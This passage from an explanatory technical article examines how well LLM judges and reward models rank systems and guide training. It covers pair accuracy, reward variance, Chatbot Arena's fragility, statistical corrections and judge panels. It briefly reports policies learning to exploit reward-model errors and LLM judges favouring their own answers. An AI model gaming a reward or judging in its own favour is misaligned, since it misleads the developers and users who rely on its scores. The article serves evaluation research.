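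Reward models as a group therefore seem to have an advantage on RewardBench that doesn't carry over to ranking, but recent tuning doesn't explain it well. The kind of pairs in the benchmark is a better explanation, since it would favour old and new reward models alike. The comparison includes only two general LLMs, and the format of their answers also affects their results.

Overfitting is an even less likely explanation for Gao and colleagues' results. Their 12 judges were general LLMs, and most of the developers had little reason to tune them for a judge benchmark. Some of these LLMs may have seen benchmark prompts in training, as the RewardBench team suspects of Llama 3.1 405B. But on AlpacaFarm, where pair accuracy and the system ranking came from the same verdicts, familiarity with the prompts would have affected both.

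## Which measure predicts success in training

Developers mostly build reward models to train other models. In training, the reward model usually compares answers from a single model, called the policy. If it scores all of the policy's answers too high or too low by the same amount, their order doesn't change, but random error can put a worse answer first on any given prompt. In a ranking of systems, random errors tend to average out over many prompts, while a constant error in one system's scores can change its rank.

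### One error, two uses

Suppose that a system's answers to a prompt vary in quality with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that system X's answers are on average 2 points better than system Y's. One reward model underrates X by 8 points, but its noise has a standard deviation of only 3. Another has no offset, but its noise has a standard deviation of 20. If quality and noise both follow bell curves, the two perform as follows:

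| | Large offset, little noise | No offset, much noise |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the better of two answers from X | 91% | 65% |
| Quality gained by keeping the best of 16 answers from X | 16.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Chance of ranking X above Y on 1,000 prompts | practically 0% | 98% |

The second row comes from

gain = 1.77 × quality SD² / √(quality SD² + noise SD²)

where 1.77 is the average lead, in standard deviations, of the best of 16 random draws. A perfect reward model would gain 17.7 points. The first reward model comes close to that but is useless for comparing X with Y, while the second ranks them well and selects poorly.

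Some training methods cancel a constant error in the rewards exactly. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the policy write several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so adding a constant to every reward in the group has no effect, as *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves. The paper also shows that a judge that gives nearly the same score to every answer adds almost no information about which is better.

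Real offsets cancel less completely. A reward model that overrates a system because it scores long answers too highly will also favour that system's longer answers over its shorter ones, so training will push the policy towards length. Some random error also averages out in training, which covers thousands of prompts, but not in best-of-N sampling.

A judge can also agree well with reference scores across prompts but be poor at selecting the best answer to a given prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 over all answers, but only 0.27 within prompts. Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts, which doesn't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt. The judge picked the best answer 32% of the time, compared with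 25% by chance, and achieved 21% of the improvement possible with perfect selection.

Ties were part of the problem, since the judge gave two answers to the same prompt equal scores in about two-thirds of cases. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the achieved share of the possible improvement from 21% to 61%, though the gain was less consistent with four answers.

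### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, compared both kinds of measure with the results of training. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, includes 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes on answers from 20 systems. From these votes they calculated each reward model's pair accuracy, leaving out ties, and the correlation between its ranking of the 20 systems and the human ranking.

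They then trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each with a different reward model. The original model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For every prompt, the answer the reward model ranked highest became the preferred answer, and one at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then made the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. Chatbot Arena visitors compared the trained copies with one another and with three unaltered Llama models, casting 12,190 votes in six days.

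| Reward model | Pair accuracy | Rho with the human ranking of systems | Arena score of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
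| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

The model scored 1178 before training, so training with four of the nine reward models did not improve it. Frick and colleagues report that pair accuracy was the best predictor of the final score, while the two rank correlations had almost no relation to it. The figures in the table give a correlation of 0.71 for pair accuracy and −0.05 for rho.

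Skywork-Gemma-2-27B fits the offset-and-noise account well. Of the nine reward models, it ranked the 20 systems best but was the least accurate on pairs, and training with it did not improve the model. OffsetBias ranked the systems worst, but training with it improved the model by 22 points. InternLM2-20B is harder to explain, because it scored close to InternLM2-7B on both tests, yet training with InternLM2-7B produced a much better model.

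Frick and colleagues suggest that pair accuracy predicts training success better because it checks every preference separately, whereas a system ranking merges them. That is plausible, but nine models are very few. The 95% interval for the correlation with training success runs from about 0.1 to 0.9 for pair accuracy and from −0.7 to 0.6 for rho, so ranking skill could still be moderately linked to success. The result for pair accuracy also depends heavily on the two Athene models, which some of the same researchers had developed. Without them, the correlation for pair accuracy falls to 0.28, although the one for rho falls further, to −0.62.

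The benchmark also has a test that is closer to training, in which the reward model compares correct and incorrect answers that one LLM wrote to the same question, in subjects such as maths and coding. Average accuracy on this test has a correlation of 0.60 with the final scores. That is slightly below the correlation for accuracy on the votes, although this test should predict best if cancelling offsets were all that mattered. The likely reason is that visitors also decided the final scores, and they don't vote on correctness alone. RewardBench scores, by contrast, correlated negatively with the results of training.

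Frick and colleagues published pair accuracy and ranking skill, both measured on the same votes, for 29 judges: 15 set-ups of prompted LLMs, 13 reward models and a rule that always prefers the longer answer. Across this wide range of judges, the two measures agree fairly well, with a rho of 0.68, or 0.82 without Skywork-Gemma-2-27B. Among the nine reward models used in training, however, rho is only 0.20. The length rule matched 59.8% of votes, a higher share than three of those nine models, but its ranking of systems had a rho of just 0.34 with the human ranking.

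### Good selectors that train badly

Malik and colleagues compared RewardBench 2 scores with the performance of reward models in two uses. The first was best-of-16 selection. The language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven sets of tasks, including maths, coding and factual questions, and each of 113 reward models chose one answer per prompt. The scores of the chosen answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' benchmark scores, so a test of single judgments predicted selection well.

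Seventeen of the reward models were used to train a policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which the reward model scores answers as the policy generates them. The policy was again Tulu, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from Tulu | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
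| Built from Tulu, weak on the benchmark | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from Tulu, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark identified the worst reward models but not the best. In the first row, two reward models with scores 19 points apart produced nearly identical results. The three reward models built from Llama had the highest benchmark scores and were the best selectors, but training with them barely improved the policy.

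Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should start from the same lineage as the policy and use similar training prompts. Lineage has a narrow meaning here, with Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct counting as different lineages even though they share a base model and differ only in their later training. The evidence that lineage matters comes from three reward models built from one outside model, so the problem may be specific to that model. The gap was the same under a second setting for how far the policy could move from its starting point.

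A reward model built from Tulu was the better choice for training Tulu, but it would give Tulu a small unfair advantage on a leaderboard. In a separate test on 977 prompts, Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour answers from the model they were built from, or from related models.

Offsets can't explain why the Llama-based reward models are good at selecting answers but work badly for training, because in both uses all the answers come from one policy. The cause must be something that affects training but not a single selection.

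### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, propose one such property. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, whereas policy-gradient methods such as PPO also use the distances between them. If nearly all the answers that a policy is likely to write get the same reward, the algorithm has little reason to change the policy, even if the reward model orders them perfectly. They measure the distances by

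reward variance = average of (reward − policy's average reward)²

taken over the policy's own answers to a prompt. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. They put reward models on a common scale first, because otherwise multiplying every reward by ten would seem to help.

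The variance in reward scores depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model may separate very good answers from very bad ones but give almost equal scores to the mediocre answers that one policy writes. That policy would then learn slowly, though another might learn quickly from the same reward model.

To test this, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with six reward models. They used scores from another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward in place of human judgment. They trained five of the six on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers by other models. The sixth was ArmoRM with the gaps between its scores compressed, so it was 100% accurate by definition but had a variance of only 0.11, against 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. Training with it raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models.

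| Property of the reward model | Correlation with true improvement after one pass through the data |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own answers | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other models' answers | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

The artificial sixth model strongly influences the negative values, so they don't mean that accuracy is harmful. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship depends on which reward models are compared. The other five models rank in the same order by accuracy on the policy's own answers as by variance, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

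Accuracy matters more in long training runs. With imperfect reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall as the policy learned to exploit their errors. In a second experiment, with four public reward models and several policies, the best reward model depended on the policy. Training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own scores the most, but the true reward did not rise accordingly because the model was inaccurate.

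Neither pair accuracy nor a system ranking measures reward variance. The answer format may create a similar conflict for LLM judges. Labels work well for ranking systems but produce many ties, and a policy learns nothing from a tie. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore counts the ties within each group of answers when it evaluates judges for training. If six of eight answers get a reward of 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0, 15 of the 28 pairs are tied.

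### Errors that help

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) continues this work and argues that some errors even speed up training. Suppose the best answer deserves a reward of 1 and is rare, a mediocre answer deserves 0.8 and is common, and all others deserve −1. With correct rewards, the policy first learns to give the mediocre answer almost every time, and it can keep doing so for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the policy learns the best answer without first settling on the mediocre one. Pair accuracy penalizes this useful error as much as any other.

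Another study introduced a version of accuracy that ignores a misranking if the worse answers score below the policy's average reward, since training will rarely favour such answers. When four small policies were each trained with 13 reward models, the new measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but every correlation was below 0.4 and some were negative. Results were similar when accuracy was measured on RewardBench 2. As in the earlier study, the "true" reward came from another reward model, although a check with a GPT judge showed the same trends.

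Judges with similar benchmark scores can produce different results in training. In *R-Align* (2026), Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B performed about equally well on three pairwise benchmarks. When each supervised the training of Qwen3-8B, rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the other's performance collapsed. Qwen3-14B belongs to the same model family as the policy, which may partly explain the difference.

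Benchmarks that match the training task seem to predict training results better. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used GRPO to train the same Tulu model with each of 17 reward models. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of RewardBench, explained less than 10% of the variation in results, while accuracy on the paper's cultural benchmark explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) makes a similar claim for a benchmark of personal preferences. Both papers were testing their own benchmarks.

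### Why the studies disagree

Frick and colleagues found that pair accuracy predicted training success fairly well. Malik and colleagues found that it did so only at the low end, and Razin and colleagues and Shang and colleagues found that it predicted success poorly. Differences in training method probably explain some of this variation. Frick and colleagues used the reward model only to choose which answers DPO would treat as preferred and rejected, so the distances between its scores had no effect. The other three studies used the scores themselves in training, so reward variance could affect the results.

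The studies also define success differently, as human votes, average task performance, or the score from another reward model. A reward model that teaches a pleasing style could do well on human votes and badly on task performance.

None of these studies shows that skill at ranking systems predicts success in training. Only Frick and colleagues tested this, and they found almost no relation across nine reward models. Their ranking test compared 20 systems from many developers, and offsets between systems have the most influence in that kind of comparison. Ranking successive versions of one policy would be closer to what happens in training, but none of the studies tried it.

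## Checking and correcting a judge's ranking with human votes and other judges

Pair accuracy doesn't show which systems a judge overrates or underrates. To find out, a developer has to compare the judge with something else, usually human votes or other judges, both of which also have errors.

### Errors in the human reference ranking

Unlike the judges in JuStRank, Han and Kim's judges saw the same prompts and answers as the voters, but the human ranking still contained sampling error. The ranking was based on votes on 33 of the 36 possible pairs of systems, with about 120 votes per pair. With that many votes, a system needs to win about 59% for its lead to be statistically significant, and ten of the 33 pairs had no clear winner. A judge that orders one of those ten pairs differently from the human ranking gets a lower tau, although a second sample of voters might have agreed with the judge.

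The top place on a large leaderboard can depend on very few votes. Researchers at MIT and IBM looked for the votes whose removal would change a ranking most. According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes was enough to put GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In both votes, GPT-4-0125-preview had lost to a system ranked below 40th. Such upsets strongly affect a Bradley-Terry fit because each vote's pull on the scores is proportional to the gap between the result and the predicted chance of winning. A loss by a system with a predicted 95% chance of winning pulls almost twice as hard as a loss to an equal opponent.

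Rankings based on LLM judges were about as fragile: removing nine of 49,938 verdicts changed the top place. MT-Bench, which uses expert annotators and 80 carefully written questions, was less fragile, and changing its top place required removing 92 of 3,355 judgments. These are worst cases, since losing two random votes would almost never matter. The top two systems were practically tied, so a judge that swaps them has made no serious mistake.

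Developers can also influence the reference ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critique presented at NeurIPS 2025, reports that a few providers tested several private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena before release and could withhold the weaker scores. One provider tested 27 variants. If all 27 were equally good and each received 2,000 votes, chance alone would put the best score about 16 points too high, a lead that corresponds to a win rate of 52.3%.

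LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. The company estimates the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to shrink towards zero as new votes come in. It says the critique's figure of more than 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary variance. The rough calculation above gives a similar 14 points for LMArena's case. A boost of this size can swap neighbouring systems but can't move a weak system to the top. LMArena doesn't deny that providers test many variants, but says that any provider may do so and that helping developers find their best model is a good thing. It promised to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived after release if more than ten models had been in testing at once.

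The two sides also disagree about a claim that training on Arena data can improve performance by 112%. According to LMArena, the experiment measured that gain on Arena Hard, which uses an LLM judge instead of human voters. If so, the result shows how far training can raise a system in a judge's ranking, but not whether voters would prefer the trained system.

### What a single vote can show

Most battles on Chatbot Arena have one voter, and that person may prefer the answer most readers would reject. Han and Kim looked at the 2,351 battles in which Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all named a winner. All three disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of these battles, compared with the 3.5% expected if each had disagreed independently.

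Noisy votes could also produce these figures, which suggest that the judges share a bias. Suppose each voter picks the answer most readers prefer 75% of the time, and each judge picks it 85% of the time, with independent errors. Each judge then disagrees with the voter on 32.5% of battles. If those disagreements were independent, all three judges would disagree with the voter on 3.4% of battles. In this example they do so on 15.6%, mostly because the voter made an unusual choice and all three judges picked the answer most readers prefer. These invented rates almost exactly reproduce the real result without any shared bias among the judges.

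Han and Kim accept that they can't separate the two explanations, but they found some support for voter noise. Among the 23 pairs of systems with a clear human winner, there was only one pair that all three judges got wrong. It was also less common for all three to disagree with the voter when one system was much stronger than the other.

Arena's September 2026 analysis, *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, mainly found that LLM judges choose their own answers 70% more often than people do. More surprisingly, when 12 judges were unanimous, the voter agreed with them in 60.6% of battles, a figure Han and Kim cite from the analysis.

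Two very different situations would produce that figure. Readers might be split about 61 to 39 on every such battle, with the judges always on the majority's side. Or nearly all readers might agree with the judges on 61% of the battles and nearly all might disagree on the rest, which would mean the judges share a serious blind spot. A second vote on each battle would show which is closer to the truth, because two voters would agree only 52% of the time in the first case but nearly always in the second.

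The answer matters to anyone who uses unanimous verdicts in place of human labels. A ranking depends more on whether the other 39% of votes tend to favour particular systems. If those votes are spread evenly across systems, they only narrow the gaps between them.

Tau is too coarse to answer this, since with nine systems it depends only on the order of 36 pairs. Han and Kim's comparison of judges' and voters' scores by provider is far more sensitive, because each figure is based on 870 to 2,163 battles. Even with 870 battles, chance typically moves such a figure by only about two percentage points, so the 10- to 20-point biases they found are very unlikely to be noise.

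### Correcting a win rate with labelled prompts

If people label some of the prompts a judge has assessed, a developer can estimate the judge's errors and correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses a formula from 1978, originally for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. The paper applies it to answers that are correct or incorrect, but it also works for wins and losses without ties. It requires two rates for a pair of systems, X and Y:

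- **Sensitivity:** of the prompts where people prefer X, the share on which the judge picks X.
- **Specificity:** of the prompts where people prefer Y, the share on which the judge picks Y.

The corrected win rate for X is then

corrected win rate = (judge's win rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For example, people preferred X on 55% of prompts, and Judge A picked X on 45%. The judge never picked X when people preferred Y, so its sensitivity is 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.818 and its specificity is 1. The formula gives (0.45 + 1 − 1) / (0.818 + 1 − 1) = 0.55, which is the true win rate and restores the correct order.

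The correction works only with error rates measured on this pair of systems. Suppose the developer instead measures them on many pairs together, listing the two systems in each pair in random order. Errors for and against the system listed first then balance out, so if the judge is 90% accurate overall, its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90. The formula gives (0.45 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.44, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure. Whenever the two rates are equal and above one half, the formula only moves the judge's win rate further from 0.5 and never changes which system is ahead. Pooled error rates can therefore correct an understated gap between two systems, but not a ranking reversed by the judge's favouritism towards one of them.

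Real judges do treat pairs differently, as their preferences for and against particular providers show. But labelling every pair quickly becomes impractical, since the 63 systems in JuStRank form 1,953 pairs. Estimating one offset for each system from labelled comparisons with many opponents needs fewer labels. This assumes that the judge overrates a system by about the same amount against every opponent.

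### How many labels a judge can save

The corrected win rate is itself uncertain, because the developer estimates the error rates from a limited number of labels. If s₁ is the sensitivity, s₀ the specificity, p the judge's win rate on n prompts and w the corrected one, then

variance of w = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − w)² × s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + w² × s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁] / (s₀ + s₁ − 1)²

where m₁ is the number of labelled prompts on which people prefer X and m₀ the number on which they prefer Y. Extra verdicts from the judge reduce only the term with n. The denominator approaches zero as the judge approaches random guessing, so the uncertainty becomes enormous for weak judges.

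A developer with human labels could also ignore the judge and simply count the votes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* discusses another method, prediction-powered inference, which can be more precise than the formula. In its simplest form, it starts with the human win rate on the labelled prompts and adjusts it for how typical those prompts are:

combined estimate = human win rate on labelled prompts + (judge's win rate on all prompts − judge's win rate on labelled prompts)

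Suppose that people prefer X on 58% of the labelled prompts, while the judge picks X on 47% of the labelled prompts and 45% of all prompts. The labelled prompts seem to favour X by two points, so subtracting two points from 58% gives an estimate of 56% for human preference across all prompts. A refined version multiplies the adjustment by a weight, which is small if the judge's verdicts predict the human votes poorly.

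The table shows how many human labels each of the two methods needs to match the precision of 1,000 votes without a judge. The figures are again for a system that people prefer on 55% of prompts, with unlimited verdicts from the judge and the best possible weight.

| Judge | Correction formula | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A: 90% accurate, all errors against X | 490 | 330 |
| 90% accurate, random errors | 570 | 360 |
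| 70% accurate, random errors | 5,300 | 840 |
| Judge B: 65% accurate, random errors | 10,200 | 910 |

Judge A ranks the two systems in the wrong order but saves two-thirds of the labels once the developer corrects it, while Judge B gets the order right without correction but saves only 9%. If the judge's errors are random, the formula beats plain counting only if the judge matches about 85% of votes. At Flash-Lite's level of about 70%, the formula would be far worse than using the votes alone, and the combined estimate would save about one label in six.

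The formula has one advantage over prediction-powered inference, which can give a biased result if the labelled prompts differ from the rest, for instance because X does unusually well on them. The formula remains valid in that case as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both sets.

Dorner and colleagues proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, no correction can save more than half the human labels. For example, if a system answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge marks 90% of its answers correctly, the saving is at most 44%, which occurs when all the judge's errors are rejections of correct answers. This maximum approaches 50% as both accuracy rates approach 100%. The limit often applies to tests of leading models, because a more accurate judge often doesn't exist.

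The limit matters less for contests between similar systems, where the win rate to estimate is near 50% and many judges match more than half the votes. Judge A's saving of two-thirds is consistent with the limit because its accuracy of 90% is well above X's win rate of 55%. Real judges on Chatbot Arena, however, agree with individual voters too rarely to replace many of them.

Developers can also train a judge on a large set of votes. Arena says that its reward model predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than leading LLM judges, including GPT-5. Such a model should reflect the voters' tastes more closely, but also their biases.

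### What a second judge adds

Developers without human labels often repeat a comparison with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this practice on the 23 pairs of systems with a clear human winner. A judge reached a conclusion on a pair if the win rate computed from its judgments was significantly above or below 50%, and a conclusion counted as replicated if two judges reached it. The table shows how often these conclusions matched the human result.

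| Source of the conclusion | Pairs with a conclusion | Correct conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna | 8 | 7 |
| Majority of all five judges | 21 | 20 |

On average, 80% of a single judge's conclusions were correct, compared with 90% of replicated conclusions. The whole gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Combining Haiku with Flash-Lite didn't improve accuracy, because both made the same single error. Combining either of them with Luna left a conclusion on only 35% of the pairs. Those conclusions were slightly less reliable than the better judge's own, but eight pairs are too few for that difference to be meaningful.

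Han and Kim stress that users can't tell from the agreement between two judges whether the second judge is good or bad. The number of pairs on which the judges reach no shared conclusion is more informative. Someone who ran Haiku and Luna would see that they rarely agreed and know that at least one was unreliable. A third judge could suggest which one, although two judges with the same bias would outvote a sound one.

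Using a better judge helped more than collecting more verdicts from the same one. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts on nearly every pair, while Opus failed on several pairs at every sample size. The majority vote of all five judges failed on three pairs even with the largest samples. For four of the five judges, the median pair needed no more verdicts than human votes, but this comparison is coarse and doesn't show the failures, since Opus's median was as good as Haiku's.

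Running the same judge again adds even less, because a judge can repeat the same errors each time. When Han and Kim ran judges on the same 500 battles three times, Flash-Lite gave identical verdicts on every battle and Haiku did so on 94% of them.

Verdicts are also cheap enough for a developer to test many judges. The study's 60,000 responses cost about $157 in total, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. Human labels, which the developer needs to decide which judge to trust, are scarcer.

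### Sharing the work among a panel

Using several judges on every answer multiplies the cost. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) propose assigning answers to the judges in turn, so that each judge scores an equal share of every system's answers. Each judge's leniency or strictness then has equal weight in a system's average score, and each answer needs only one judge.

They tested the idea with five LLMs that served as both systems and judges. On the 80 questions of MT-Bench, scored from 1 to 10, they split the variation in each system's score into parts due to the question, the randomness of the answer, the judge and everything else. The variance between judges ranged from 0.34 to 0.95, so the judges' average scores for the same system typically differed from the panel's average by 0.6 to 1.0 points. When one randomly chosen judge scored one answer per question, the choice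 of judge accounted for more than 94% of the variance in a system's overall score.

That percentage overstates the effect on rankings, because a judge that is equally strict with every system doesn't change their order. Estimated roughly from the published averages, about 60% of the judge variance, on average, comes from judges being strict or lenient with all five systems. The remaining 40% comes from judges treating systems differently, and only this part can change the order. It still amounts to about 0.45 points, whereas the panel's average scores for the top three systems were within 0.14 points of one another.

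Judges can rank the same system very differently. As a judge, Qwen 2.5 7B scored all five systems between 7.87 and 8.02 and tied itself with Gemini 3 Flash for first place, while every other judge ranked Qwen last.

The next table shows how well each arrangement reproduced the full panel's ranking with five judge calls per question. The last column gives the share of repeated trials in which the wrong system came first.

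| Arrangement | Tau with the panel's ranking | Wrong system first |
|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 0.66 | 51% |
| A random judge for each answer | 0.92 | 33% |
| All five judges on one answer | 0.94 | 27% |
| Judges in turn | 0.96 | 20% |

Most of the improvement comes from using more than one judge, and how the judges divide the work matters less. On MindEval, a benchmark of simulated therapy conversations, a single judge's ranking already reached a tau of 0.91 against the panel's average, and all three ways of dividing the work reached about 0.99. Zhu and colleagues did not compare these rankings with human votes, so the study shows only how to approximate a panel with less judging. Any bias that all the judges share remains in the average.

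A panel can also outvote its best member. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, give an example in which judges compare a correct but terse piece of code with a polished one that has a fatal bug. A judge with coding expertise prefers the correct code 62% of the time, while two general judges prefer it only 15% of the time. Pooled, the three judges prefer it 31% of the time, and collecting more verdicts makes the wrong result look more certain.

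Yu and colleagues fit a model that estimates a consensus ranking, how strongly each judge follows it, and how each judge systematically departs from it. In the coding example, the model would show that one judge disagrees with the others. But it defines the consensus as the average over the judges, so it would still rank the faulty code first. Correcting the ranking requires information from outside the data that the dissenting judge is the expert.

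### Why comparisons alone cannot reveal bias

The same difficulty affects attempts to remove a known bias statistically. A natural approach is to add the length of each answer to the Bradley-Terry model and estimate how much the judge rewards it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that the judge's verdicts don't contain the information this requires. In their model, the judge's preference depends on

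difference in quality + bonus × difference in length + preference for the answer shown first

Suppose answer X is long, answer Y is short, and a judge that shows no preference for either position picks X 65% of the time. On the Bradley-Terry scale, that is a lead of 0.62 for X. Many combinations of quality and bonus add up to this lead:

| Explanation | X's lead in quality | Judge's bonus for length | Sum |
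|---|---|---|---|
| The judge is unbiased | 0.62 | 0 | 0.62 |
| The judge is mildly biased | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| The judge is strongly biased and Y is better | −0.38 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

All three explanations predict exactly the same verdicts, however many answers or verdicts the developer collects. Raising the quality of every long answer and lowering the bonus by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged. Xu and colleagues checked 48 sets of verdicts from real judges and found that changing the bonus made no difference to how well the model fitted. Using 26 times as many comparisons didn't help. Position bias is an exception, because a judge can see the same two answers in both orders.

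A statistics program will still return a "corrected" score because it makes an additional assumption, which in this model is that quality is unrelated to length. Xu and colleagues tested the correction on sets of 30 answers for which they had made this true. With the correction, Llama-3.1-8B placed 82% of the five best answers in its top five, up from 50%. The correction made no difference for the strongest judges, which had little length bias. When longer answers are better, the correction removes real differences in quality from the scores. It became harmful once the correlation between quality and length passed a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up.

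The proof covers single answers, each with a fixed length. A system's answers vary in length across prompts, which lets a model estimate a bonus for length. But the estimate is right only if the system's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones, so the correction depends on an assumption, though a different one. A length correction can still work well in practice, as it did in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. Human votes were needed to justify the correction there, because the judge's own verdicts could not.

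Xu and colleagues offer two solutions. The first uses a small set of trusted labels to check whether the correction improves agreement before applying it. With at least ten labels, no harmful correction passed their check in 6,000 simulated decisions, although they say their sample can only rule out a rate above 6%. The second shows the judge a short and a long version of the same content. The two versions are equal in quality by design, so any preference between them reveals the bonus. This works only if the rewriting changes nothing that matters, which is hard to guarantee when an LLM does it.

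### Choosing a judge to rank systems

Someone who needs a judge for a ranking could proceed as follows.

1. **Collect human labels on the same prompts and answers that the judge will see.** Include every system, and decide beforehand whether the labels should come from typical users or experts. If a judge matches 70% of votes, 400 labelled comparisons per system measure its bias towards each system to within about five percentage points. For nine systems, this takes 1,800 labels, since each comparison involves two systems. Give some battles several voters to see how often people agree.
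2. **Test several judges, including cheap ones, in the exact format they will use.** Show the answers in both orders and record ties and unusable replies.
3. **Compare each judge's win rates with the human ones, system by system.** Reject judges that strongly favour or penalise particular systems, even if their pair accuracy is high. Use tau only for pairs of systems with a clear human winner, and check close pairs separately. Choose the judge on half of the labels and measure its performance on the other half, because the best of many judges will look better than it is.
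4. **If two or more judges pass, share the answers among them in turn.** Give each judge the same share of every system's answers. Also run the judges separately on some of the prompts, and treat pairs of systems on which they disagree as undecided.
5. **Spend the remaining human labels on close pairs that affect a decision.** Combine them with the judge's verdicts only if the judge agrees with people often enough to save a worthwhile number of labels.
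6. **Repeat the check when a new kind of system joins the ranking.** This applies especially to systems whose developers used the judge, or a related model, to build them.
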